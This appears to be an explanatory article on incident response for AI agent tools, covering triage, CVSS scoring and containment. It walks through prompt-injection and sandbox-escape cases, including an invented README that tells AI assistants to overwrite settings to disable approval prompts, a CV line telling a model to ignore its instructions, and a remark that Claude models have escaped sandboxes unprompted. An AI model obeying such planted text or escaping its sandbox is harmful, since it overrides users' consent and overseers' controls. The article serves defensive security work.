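# Incident response for AI agent tools: containment, disclosure, CVE filing and regression tests

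## How an agent, its plugins and its sandbox fit together, and what incident response is

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer as well as write text. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software performs it and returns the result to the model. Programmers use agents to change code, and companies connect them to mail, databases and cloud accounts. Incident response is an organisation's work of noticing a security failure in its systems, limiting the damage, finding the cause, telling those affected and restoring service. The practice is older than AI agents, and most of it applies to them. Where it needs changing, this is usually because of how the parts of an agent divide the work.

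### One tool call, from the model to the machine

The model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The agent host, also called the harness, is the program that queries the model in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment and the user's message. The model then returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls the `shell` tool with a command that prints a README file. The host runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds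 of tool calls, and earlier messages and results stay in the prompt until the host condenses them to save space.

Some tools ship with the host, and others come from plugins, which are third-party extensions that give the agent new tools or instructions. One common kind of plugin is the MCP server, a program that offers tools through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol. Its tools appear in the same list as the host's own, and the model calls them the same way.

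The sandbox, approval prompts and credentials all limit what a call can do. The sandbox is the restricted environment in which the agent's code and commands should stay. It might allow writing in one project folder, called the workspace, and block the network. With an approval prompt, the host asks the user before a risky call goes ahead. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to reach other services, and they limit what it can do there. For example, a token that can only read a mailbox cannot send mail from it.

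Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with the host, and that tools from MCP servers "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". A plugin may therefore run with all the rights of the user who started it, even though the shell is confined to its folder.

On its way to the machine a tool call passes six points where software or a person can check it:

1. The host chooses which texts enter the prompt, and can mark web pages, files and plugin output as material from outside.
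2. The model returns a tool call and the host parses it. The host can reject an unknown tool or an argument of the wrong type.
3. The host compares the call with its permission rules, then allows it, refuses it or shows an approval prompt.
4. The tool receives the arguments. A shell command starts inside the sandbox. A plugin has to check for itself, for instance, that a path lies within the workspace.
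5. The operating system applies file permissions and network rules; a remote service applies the limits of the credential.
6. The result comes back to the host, which can log and inspect it before adding it to the prompt for the next query.

Type checks, permission rules, path checks and file permissions are ordinary code and give the same result for the same input. An approval prompt is less reliable because it depends on how carefully a person reads it. Marking text as untrusted is weaker still because the model can ignore the mark.

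### Prompt injection, and why the host cannot trust the model's output

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the model treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview. In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, a value typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never reads a value as a command. A language model can't separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whoever wrote it. Training the model to rank its instructions above other text and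 marking off outside content both make attacks less likely to succeed. Filters for known phrases are easy to evade, because an attacker can keep rewording the text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

If that is right, and nothing in the current design of these models suggests otherwise, the host has to assume that any tool call could be the attacker's. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be validated before it is executed. In the survey's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The chosen project's README contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program from a hostile address. A host that copies the README into the prompt and runs whatever the model returns will run the attacker's program.

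Dehghantanha nonetheless counts the model's weights among the parts the system must be able to trust, along with the sandbox, the secret store and the code that validates calls. Tampered weights would undermine everything built on them, but even an intact model can pass on an attacker's instructions. User input, outside content and plugin output count as untrusted.

David C measures the risk by supposing that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. On this measure, only deterministic protections outside the model count. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party is limited to that party's privileges. While an agent reads mail from strangers, for example, it would have only the tools one would give a stranger.

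### An invented example: notes-export

In this invented example, an agent host, version 4.2.0, runs a third-party plugin named notes-export, version 1.3.1, which saves text from a session to a file. The plugin is allowed to write only inside the workspace, and the host relies on the plugin to enforce that limit. The host asks for approval before risky shell commands but not before exports.

A user, Ana, clones a public repository to `/home/ana/demo` and opens that folder as her workspace. The repository contains `notes/latest.md`, which looks like a document but is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects any program opening it to another path. This link points outside the workspace to `/home/ana/.agent/settings.json`, where the host keeps its settings. The repository's README contains an instruction for AI assistants to export a project note to `notes/latest.md`, along with the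 text to write. That text is a valid settings file that turns off approval prompts. The model follows the README and calls notes-export.

The plugin checks the path first. `/home/ana/demo/notes/latest.md` begins with the workspace path, so the check passes. When the plugin then opens the file, the operating system follows the link, and the plugin writes the text into the host's settings. The next time the host reads its settings, it stops asking for approval, and a command that needed Ana's consent runs without it. If the plugin had resolved the link before checking, it would have compared the true destination with the workspace and refused to write.

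This attack depends on two faults, which different people are responsible for. The plugin checks a path before resolving it, which allows a sandbox escape, a write outside the area that policy permits. The host lets a plugin write to its settings file, which turns the escape into a privilege escalation, a gain of rights that the user never granted. Fixing either fault would stop this attack. But if only the host's developer acts, the plugin can still overwrite Ana's other files. Fixing only the plugin would leave the host's settings open to the next plugin with a careless path check.

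### Vulnerability, near miss and incident

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an untrusted party cross a security boundary, which is a limit the developer promises to enforce. People often disagree about where that boundary lies in an agent. A vulnerability exists even if nobody has used it. The invented notes-export 1.3.1, for example, was vulnerable from the day of its release.

The standard US definition of an incident comes from a 2014 federal statute. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) adopt it in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, their guide for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also known as SP 800-61r3. The guide defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently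 jeopardizes", without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. Ana has an incident as soon as the settings change, even if the attacker never runs a command, because the change compromises the integrity of her host.

A near miss is an attack or fault that starts to run but is stopped before it does harm. Suppose another user clones the same repository on a machine where the settings file is read-only. The plugin tries to write to the file and the operating system refuses. Two careful teams could classify that refusal differently, because the statutory definition of an incident includes imminent threats. Nelson and colleagues address this by having each organisation define its criteria in advance and declare an incident when events meet them. The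 label matters less to the plugin's maintainer, because a refused write to the settings file is evidence of the same flaw as a successful one.

Some bodies use "AI incident" much more broadly. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), applies the term to AI behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond what society or an organisation will tolerate. This includes many cases where nobody crossed a security boundary. The institute notes that teams often detect such cases as ordinary security incidents and link them to the AI only after later analysis.

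### The response cycle

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and lessons cannot wait until the end. Their 2025 revision therefore organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous groundwork that also serves purposes beyond incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Improvement, a category within Identify, forms a level between the two, where organizations collect lessons from every activity as they arise.

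The new scheme keeps the older terms containment and eradication as parts of Respond. Containment keeps an incident from expanding, and eradication removes the attacker's footholds and the flaws that let them in.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, has adapted the scheme for AI systems. The table lists the NIST functions alongside selected entries from CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

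| Function | Meaning in the NIST guide | CoSAI's version for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, expectations and policy | Decide who may put new model weights into production; fix the responsibilities of vendors by contract |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Keep an inventory of models, prompts, tools, connectors and data sources |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Grant least privilege; validate input and filter output |
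| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Correlate logs from model queries, tool executions and chat sessions |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Switch to safe snapshots, throttle interfaces, revoke leaked keys, remove root causes, coordinate disclosure |
| Recover | Restore assets and operations | Roll back models or agent state; retrain where necessary; test before full service |
| Improvement (within Identify) | Feed lessons into all functions | Update threat models, playbooks, monitoring and adversarial training |

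Much of CoSAI's version concerns the model, which is often the wrong place to look for a plugin flaw. Retraining would not help Ana, because the attack did not change her model. The advice that fits her case is a short entry on containing agents, which recommends disabling tools, strengthening authorisation and checking for least privilege. Nelson and colleagues deliberately leave out detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much for a single static publication. The two documents give a common order of work and common names for its steps, but the people who build and run agent tools have to supply much of the technical detail.

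### What differs from ordinary software

Attackers can deliver their instructions as data. In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2025) contrasts a typical data breach with an attacker who asks a chatbot the right questions instead of breaking in. With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to interact with the system directly. The hostile text may be in a README, a CV or an email, and it can sit there for months before an agent reads it. Responders who look only for malicious programs will miss it.

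A trusted process then does the damage. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that makes a request on behalf of someone who has fewer. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. In the notes-export example, Ana installed the plugin and started the host that calls it, and the plugin writes to a file under her account. She has no malware to delete and no breached account to disable, which are two of the eradication steps that Nelson and colleagues list. Nearly all the work is therefore in their remaining step, identifying and mitigating every vulnerability the attacker exploited. Investigators also have to work out which instruction triggered an action that looks like the user's own in most records.

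The same input may also fail to reproduce the attack, because a model generally does not return exactly the same output twice. CoSAI therefore advises keeping the model's raw output as evidence. Only the model's part of the chain varies in this way. On a second run the model may ignore Ana's README, but the faulty path check in notes-export 1.3.1 will follow the link every time.

### Who does what

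Four parties can act on a flaw like this one. The host developer writes the program that runs the loop and decides what plugins may access. The plugin maintainer writes and releases the plugin. The registry is the catalogue users install it from. The operator, Ana in the example, is the person or organisation that runs the agent on their own machines, with their own data and credentials.

CoSAI divides responsibility between two groups, providers and consumers. Providers, who include model developers, agent developers and those who host the interfaces, are responsible for the robustness of the model, the infrastructure and standard guardrails. Consumers, meaning application developers and end organisations, are responsible for controlling prompts and context, filtering within the application, monitoring compliance and detecting incidents. The maintainer of a small plugin fits neither group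 well, and the registry has no obvious place in either. In the invented case, though, each of the four parties can do or know something the others cannot. Only the maintainer can publish a corrected notes-export under that name. The host developer can block every plugin's access to the settings file at once. The registry can withdraw version 1.3.1 and may know who installed it. Ana can stop her agent, revoke its credentials and preserve her logs, and only she knows what data it could reach.

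Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations settle such divisions in contracts before anything goes wrong, including who may switch off a service and what information the parties may share. But someone who installs a free plugin from a public registry usually has no contract with its maintainer beyond a licence. Nelson and colleagues also note that a provider with many customers may notice an attack sooner than any one of them, because it can correlate events across all of them. A host developer or registry that receives reports from many users has much the same advantage.

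The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which nobody has settled the matter. A company's planning agent reads an outside report containing an injected command and ships goods in the middle of the night. The AI's developer says the model is normal, the provider calls the command unexpected, and the user company never learns the cause. The same could happen to Ana. The maintainer of notes-export could truthfully say that the host left its settings open, and the host's developer could truthfully say that the plugin broke its one rule.

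## When a sandbox escape or privilege escalation is a vulnerability

A flaw, however harmful, is a vulnerability only if it lets an untrusted party cross a security boundary, meaning a limit that the developer promises to enforce. The maintainer of notes-export and the developer of the host can therefore agree on every fact of Ana's case and still disagree about who, if anyone, has a vulnerability to fix, because the answer depends on what each of them had promised. Most disputes over reports about agent tools are about what the developer promised and who counts as untrusted.

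### The same event under two trust models

In a trust model, a developer states which parties a product relies on and which it protects against. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, sets out its trust model in its *Security Policy* (2026). Plugins load into the same process as the gateway, the program that runs the agent, and have all of that program's rights on the machine. The helper function that runs commands for plugins is a convenience and provides no isolation. OpenClaw therefore expects an installed plugin to be able to read files and run commands, and it rejects reports that show only malicious behaviour from a plugin the user chose to install.

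Docker, by contrast, treats the workload inside a sandbox as untrusted (OSV, 2026). Its product Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines (VMs), which are simulated computers with their own operating system kernel. Docker's record for CVE-2026-12039 in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in which the sandbox looked up domain names without checking its network policy. Code inside could therefore send data past the allowlist by hiding it in the names it looked up. Docker treated this as a vulnerability, whereas an OpenClaw plugin that sends data to an outside server is using rights it already has.

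Whether a sandboxed agent's action is a vulnerability can depend on the operator's settings and on what the vendor has undertaken to enforce. Docker's *Security model* gives the agent full privileges inside the VM, including administrator rights, and Docker's *Isolation layers* names the hypervisor, the software that separates the VM from the host machine, as the control that counts. Becoming administrator inside the VM is therefore normal. Writing to the host's disk can be normal too, because what Docker calls direct mode gives the agent write access to the user's working folder. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes read-only runtime mount writable through its shared-export alias* (2026) describes a flaw that let code in a sandbox write to a host folder the operator had attached read-only. Docker published it as CVE-2026-18171 in August 2026. The same write might have been normal in a folder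 shared in direct mode, but Docker had undertaken to honour the read-only setting.

### Four questions for triage

Triage is the first sorting of a report, in which the developer decides whether it describes a vulnerability and how urgent it is. Four questions, taken in order, settle most reports about agents. Here they are with the answers for the invented notes-export flaw:

1. Who controlled the input? A stranger wrote the README and put the link in the repository. Ana chose to clone it, but she chose neither the destination of the export nor its text.
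2. Which promised line did the input cross? The host permits notes-export to write only inside the workspace, and the write landed outside.
3. What did the attacker gain? First the power to overwrite a file under Ana's account, and then, through the settings, commands that run without her consent.
4. Which settings did the attack need? Only the defaults. The host does not ask for approval before exports, and Ana had changed nothing.

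The first question comes first because its answer can end the inquiry. OpenClaw gives an example that closely resembles Ana's case, in which an assistant's owner types an export command with an absolute path and the program writes a file there on the host. OpenClaw closes such reports without changing any code. In both cases the program writes the export wherever the path points, but in Ana's case a stranger chose the path.

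A triager also has to distinguish what an attack requires from what it achieves. OpenClaw refuses reports that require prior write access to its settings directory, because it regards anyone with that access as a trusted operator. Ana's attacker starts without write access to the settings and gains it, so a rule like this would not exclude the report. Someone who skims for the words "settings file" could easily close it by mistake. OpenClaw applies the same reasoning to the memory files in a workspace, because it assumes anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator boundary. That assumption looks weak when the user has just cloned the workspace from a stranger.

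Asking about settings last stops a developer from excusing a real flaw too early. OpenClaw treats uses that its documentation advises against as out of scope, which is reasonable when the operator has read a warning and gone ahead anyway. That rule would not excuse notes-export, which fails as shipped. OpenClaw also asks reporters to reproduce the flaw on a current version and tie its impact to a documented boundary, partly because it receives so many findings from AI-driven scanners.

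### Disputes over who the attacker is

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default. On 19 February 2026 the security company Cato Networks (2026) reported two ways to escape it, which it named DuneSlide. Cursor rejected both reports four days later, explaining that its threat model did not account for misuse of MCP servers, even standard and harmless ones. On 26 February Cato escalated the reports to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both escapes, and the CVE identifiers followed in June.

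Cursor's initial rejection addressed how hostile text reached the agent, but the vulnerability was the failure to keep unapproved writes inside the workspace. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record of the flaw, puts it in the same class as the fault in notes-export, where a program follows a link without establishing where it leads. Cursor did resolve the path before a write to confirm that it stayed in the workspace. When the resolution failed, Cursor should have refused the write, but it used the unresolved path and wrote without approval. The result would have been the same whether the instruction came from a README or the model generated it unprompted. Cursor's own security team soon reversed the rejection.

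In July 2026 the firm Accomplish AI demonstrated SharedRoot, a flaw that let Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork escape its sandbox. As 9to5Mac explains, users had reason to expect that the agent would work inside a VM and reach only the folders they had explicitly granted. According to The Hacker News, Cowork shared the Mac's entire file system with the VM, with write access, and relied on the VM to hide it from every account except the administrator's. A known flaw in the VM's kernel let an ordinary process become administrator. The agent could then read and change anything the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 people were running local sessions.

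Anthropic closed the report as informative, a label that bug bounty programmes use for reports that need no fix. The Hacker News gives no reason for the closure. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish argues that kernel flaws like this one appear regularly, so a design that lets each new one compromise the host leaves its users "structurally one bug behind". This is his answer to the possible defence that the flaw belongs to Linux. His firm recommends sharing only the connected folders with the VM, so that an administrator inside it could reach nothing else.

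Anthropic's own account of its sandboxes implies that the VM should contain the agent as well as outside attackers. It lists model misbehaviour, a harmful action that no one asked for, as one of three kinds of risk from agents, and it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes the company's goal of "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach". It would therefore be a weak defence to say that the demonstration had no outside attacker because the researchers connected a folder and sent the message themselves. Anthropic could reply that a goal is weaker than a guarantee, but a person who granted access to one folder is unlikely to have understood the boundary as only a goal. On the four questions, the finders have the better case. The change of default lowers the number of people at risk but does not strengthen the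 boundary that local users rely on.

### Trusted plugins and a skipped check

OpenClaw trusts installed plugins and treats prompt injection as out of scope. CVE-2026-53845 is a useful test of what still counts as a vulnerability under those rules, because the harm was so slight. A hook is code that the host runs at a fixed moment, in this case before a tool call, to record the call or check it against the operator's policy. Skills are packaged instructions that a user can start with a command. Before version 2026.5.6, some skill commands reached their tools by a path that skipped the hook.

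OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in full in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, keeps the existing trust model, in which operators and plugins are trusted unless something crosses "a separate policy, approval, allowlist, sandbox, or auth boundary". The hook falls under policy. According to the advisory, the practical impact depends on how the operator uses the hook. If it is used only for logging, some log entries will be missing. If it is used to forbid certain tools, a less trusted person who can reach the skill command may be able to call a forbidden tool. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists a severity of 4.3 out of 10. Issuing the CVE was consistent with the trust model, since trusting a plugin does not oblige OpenClaw to trust everyone who can send the agent a command. A later flaw in the same part of the program was more clearly a vulnerability because it let less trusted callers carry out actions beyond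 their authorisation, as described in OffSeq's *GHSA-xm8q-45rh-546c* (2026).

OpenClaw also fixes flaws that attackers reach through an excluded entry point. Researchers at the security firm Cyera chained four flaws in its OpenShell sandbox and a related component, starting from a malicious plugin or a prompt injection that had gained code execution inside the sandbox. According to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*, version 2026.4.22 fixed all four. By the same standard, notes-export would qualify for a fix, because OpenClaw lists a path-safety bypass as grounds for a valid report and the plugin in the example is carelessly written rather than malicious.

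### When the fix moves the line

Many projects run Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in headless mode, with no person present, to review code changes or sort bug reports that strangers submit. In April 2026 Google published advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g with the maximum severity of 10.0. Despite that rating, its opening, reproduced in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), reads like a product notice announcing that Google is updating the tool "to harden workspace trust and tool allowlisting". The advisory covers two problems, which are classified differently under the definition of a boundary.

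In interactive mode, Gemini CLI required the user to trust a folder before it loaded the settings there. In headless mode it trusted every folder automatically, so a stranger could submit a code change containing settings that ran commands. This behavior was arguably consistent with the trust model, since Google had never promised that the program would distrust a folder in that mode. Google still changed the model to require an explicit declaration of trust for headless runs, and warned that existing workflows might break.

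The other problem counts as a vulnerability without any change of model. An operator could write an allowlist that permitted one harmless shell command, but in a mode that approves tool calls automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the detail of the list and allowed any shell command. The operator had restricted the program with a feature that Google provides for that purpose, and the program did not enforce the restriction. Google also recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that process strangers' bug reports. Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the people who found the problem, told Help Net Security that he had used the configuration from Google's documentation, according to its article *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. That settles the fourth triage question, because an operator who follows the vendor's documentation is not at fault.

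Meged approves of Google's phrase "Update to the Trust Model" because it names the structural problem. He contrasts it with Anthropic's handling of his reports on Claude Code Action, where each patch closed one hole and he found another. But an operator who takes Google's update for hardening may put off installing it, even though it closes a route to remote code execution. The update also leaves operators to decide whether to trust a workspace, which they can now do by setting one variable. If they set it on a workflow that handles strangers' code, they choose to make the folder's settings trusted input again.

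### A credential leak with no escape

In the Docker Sandboxes flaw CVE-2026-136998, a proxy on the host sent the user's API key directly to the wrong server. Docker keeps API keys on the host, and the proxy adds the key to the request when the agent contacts a service such as GitHub or OpenAI. Docker promises in its documentation that credential values never enter the VM. The flaw didn't break that promise, and nothing that was supposed to stay in the sandbox left it.

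The weakness was in how Docker checked the user's consent. A developer who installs a third-party agent kit, a kind of plugin, approves the domains that may receive a key. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that on later runs Docker checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the developer had approved the destination. An update to the kit could name a new destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking. The policy log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that the request contained a key.

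Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test credential. PCQuest gives the affected versions as 0.43.0 up to 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November 2026, and counts 13 service integrations that shared the faulty code. The findings do not establish widespread exploitation. Under the four questions, this is a clear vulnerability because the kit's publisher controlled the update, the boundary crossed was the approval of a destination, and the kit gained a working key. It is a privilege escalation without a sandbox escape, because the kit obtained a right the user had never granted.

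The case also shows that credentials kept out of a sandbox can still leak through the proxy that holds them, because a third party can change the proxy's configuration. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic argues that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it. This is true, but a developer who takes it to mean that the credentials are safe will overlook the proxy. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy enforce the approved destinations and treats a key with no approved destination as missing.

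### Is prompt injection a vulnerability or a delivery route?

OpenClaw's exclusion of prompt injection rests on an argument that many security engineers accept, and Meged puts it briefly: in every case he found, injection was "just the delivery mechanism". Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an untrusted party cross a line the developer promised to hold.
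2. No developer can promise that a model will never follow instructions in the text it reads.
3. An injected instruction does harm only through an action that other software carries out.
4. If that action exceeds the rights the user granted, the flaw is in the software that allowed it. If it does not, nobody has crossed a line.

It follows that prompt injection carries an attack to a vulnerability and is never one itself.

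Critics of the first premise point out that it rewards developers for promising little. OpenClaw, for example, can dismiss whole classes of report by declaring them out of scope. The reply is that a narrow promise, honestly stated, is more useful to an operator than a broad one that fails. The operator's duties also don't depend on the promise, since Ana has an incident under NIST's definition whatever the host's developer calls the cause. This reply works only if the developer made the promise public before the report arrived, because operators can't plan around a limit that the finder first learns of from the rejection letter.

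The second premise holds even though developers are working to prevent prompt injection. OpenClaw lists protection against it among the defensive engineering goals on its roadmap, which suggests that reports of it are worth reading, but developers can make injection rarer without being able to rule it out. David C doubts that anyone will fully prevent it. Docker's *17,600 Actions* says that cleaning up incoming text still matters, but that the stronger boundary is one where untrusted content cannot grant itself authority or change policy.

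The third premise is too broad. In David C's example of the system that scores CVs, the hidden line only has to change a recommendation that a recruiter then acts on. When a product exists to give judgements, a corrupted judgement is itself the harm, even if people should treat the model's output as advice. The premise holds for sandbox escapes and privilege escalations, since both need some program to write a file, run a command or open a connection.

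Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A stranger could put instructions in a software package's description, and when a user asked Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon, to describe the package, it would collect API keys and internal network details and send them out, using tools it was allowed to use. *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (The Hacker News, 2026), which reports on a related flaw, calls this one "a prompt injection vulnerability", and Docker fixed it. Apparently, then, this injection was a vulnerability even though it exceeded no rights.

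Defenders of the premise can point to Docker's fix for Gordon, which now has to ask permission before it runs a tool or connects to an outside address, as SC Media reports. The fix adds a check to the software around the model and leaves the model as suggestible as before. This defence succeeds, but it changes the premise, because the rights that count are now those of whoever wrote the text. David C endorses that rule. If a host lets a stranger's README or package description trigger actions with the user's full rights, the fault is already there, even if the user could have made every call. Meged's findings push the premise further, because some of his chains contain no wrong decision. For example, a host approves a command because the command only reads data, then publishes the output by default and exposes a secret. Notes-export follows the same pattern, with a file write at one stage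 and a settings file that the host trusts at the next. Meged recommends checking trust again when a later stage uses the result.

With that amendment, the argument helps identify where the repair belongs, but it is a poor reason to close a report. When a report mentions "injection", the triager still has to check what the injected text could reach, a step Cursor skipped in February.

### Scoring the example

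Once a report passes triage, the developer usually gives it a severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. In version 3.1 the scorer picks a value for each of eight properties, and fixed formulas turn these into a number. For notes-export, most of the choices are simple:

- Attack vector local (AV:L), because the attack works through files that Ana opens on her own machine.
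- Attack complexity low (AC:L), because the path check fails every time.
- Privileges required none (PR:N), because the attacker has no account there.
- User interaction required (UI:R), because Ana has to open the repository and start the agent.
- Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact all high (C:H/I:H/A:H), because commands can run with her rights and without her consent.

The remaining property, scope, counts as changed (S:C) when a flaw in one component does harm outside the area where that component's authority controls access. If the workspace limit is a real boundary, the attack escapes the area the host governs and reaches Ana's whole account, so the scope changes. If the limit is only a convenience, like OpenClaw's helper for running commands, the plugin already had her rights, so the scope is unchanged (S:U).

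Each of the three high impacts has a weight of 0.56, so the combined impact is 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83. The last four factors are the weights for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. With scope unchanged, the impact term is 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87. Adding exploitability gives 7.71 when calculated from unrounded values, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8. With scope changed, the impact term is 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05. Adding exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6.

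Both results fall in the band that CVSS calls high, from 7.0 to 8.9. The choice of vector and interaction can move the score further, as these results from the same formulas show:

| Attack vector and user interaction | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local, required | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Network, required | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Network, none | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Published scores show how much room this leaves the scorer. The Gemini CLI advisory has the values in the bottom row with scope changed, which gives it a 10.0. An OpenClaw flaw in vuln.today's *Docker CVE-2026-27002* (2026) has the same values with scope unchanged and scores 9.8. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* also gives 9.8 for DuneSlide. The official DuneSlide record sets user interaction to none, although the user has to type a harmless prompt. Someone who scored notes-export the same way, counting the stranger's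 repository as a network attack and Ana's request as no interaction, would raise its score from 7.8 to 9.8 on the same facts.

CVSS 4.0 drops the scope property and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. Scorers still have to decide where one system ends and another begins. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-50549 has "sandbox escape" in its title and a score of 9.3 but lists no impact on any other system, so whoever scored it counted the sandbox and the user's machine as one system. The same flaw can also get quite different scores under the two versions. The skipped hook in OpenClaw scores 4.3 under version 3.1 but 2.3 under 4.0 in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.6*, where the scorer could record that the attack depends on particular conditions.

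A severity score does not prove that a vulnerability exists. In March 2026 OpenClaw published an advisory clarifying that commands run by plugins are expected and fall inside its trust boundary. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) still lists the advisory under command injection, gives it a severity of 5.3 and recommends an upgrade. That score is higher than the one for the skipped hook, which was a real fault.

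## Containment: disabling a plugin, revoking credentials and stopping runs

Ana can act on the notes-export flaw before anyone triages or scores it. Containment of an agent tool usually begins when someone says "disable the plugin", which can mean at least five different things. Someone who has done one of them may wrongly believe the others are done too.

### Five ways to disable a plugin

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves | Who can do it | How to undo it |
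|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the plugin off in one installation | New calls to the plugin on that machine, once the host reloads its plugin list | Programs the plugin started, files it changed, credentials it copied | The operator | Switch it on again |
| Block a version from the host's side | Loading of that version by every host that receives the block | Hosts that are offline or out of date, renamed copies, earlier changes | The host developer | Lift the block or allow a corrected version |
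| Remove the plugin from the registry | New installations | Every installed copy | The registry, and often the maintainer | Relist it or publish a new version |
| Revoke its tokens | Use of those tokens at the service that issued them | Access to local files, other credentials, data already taken | The service, or the operator through the service | Issue new tokens |
| End the sessions that have it loaded | The model loop and any plugin code inside the host's process | Separate programs, and the plugin itself, which loads again at the next start | The operator, or the provider of a hosted agent | Start a new session; unsaved memory is gone |

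An operator usually needs to both disable the plugin and end the session. If the host reads its plugin list only at start-up, a disabled plugin stays in memory until the session ends. If the operator ends the session without disabling the plugin, it loads again in the next one.

Many services issue an access token, which opens an account for a limited time, and a refresh token. A program can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens, so revoking only the access token gains little. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, may revoke a banned publisher's tokens, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, but those tokens give access to ClawHub itself. Revoking them has no effect on a key that a skill has already copied from a user's machine.

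### Why registry removal does not reach installed copies

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) classes 341 of them (about 12%) as malicious and attributes 335 to a single campaign. Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, this was a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Koi sells marketplace scanning, so it benefits from a high count, but it published the names of the original 341 so others can check them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites a separate Bitdefender analysis that put the share at about 17% in the platform's first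 weeks.

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. Within about a week, it had announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub computes a hash of each skill, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks for it in VirusTotal's database, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). If there is no match, ClawHub uploads the skill for analysis. An AI tool then examines the behaviour of the whole bundle, according to OpenClaw, as quoted in Underhill's *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026).

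That analysis is the more useful part against the main campaign, because the campaign's skills contained no malware to match. They sent users to outside sites, and the Windows download was a password-protected archive that automated scanners cannot open. A tool that reads the skills' instructions might still flag the odd prerequisite. Koi's later total includes skills from before the scanning began, so it doesn't show whether the scanning worked.

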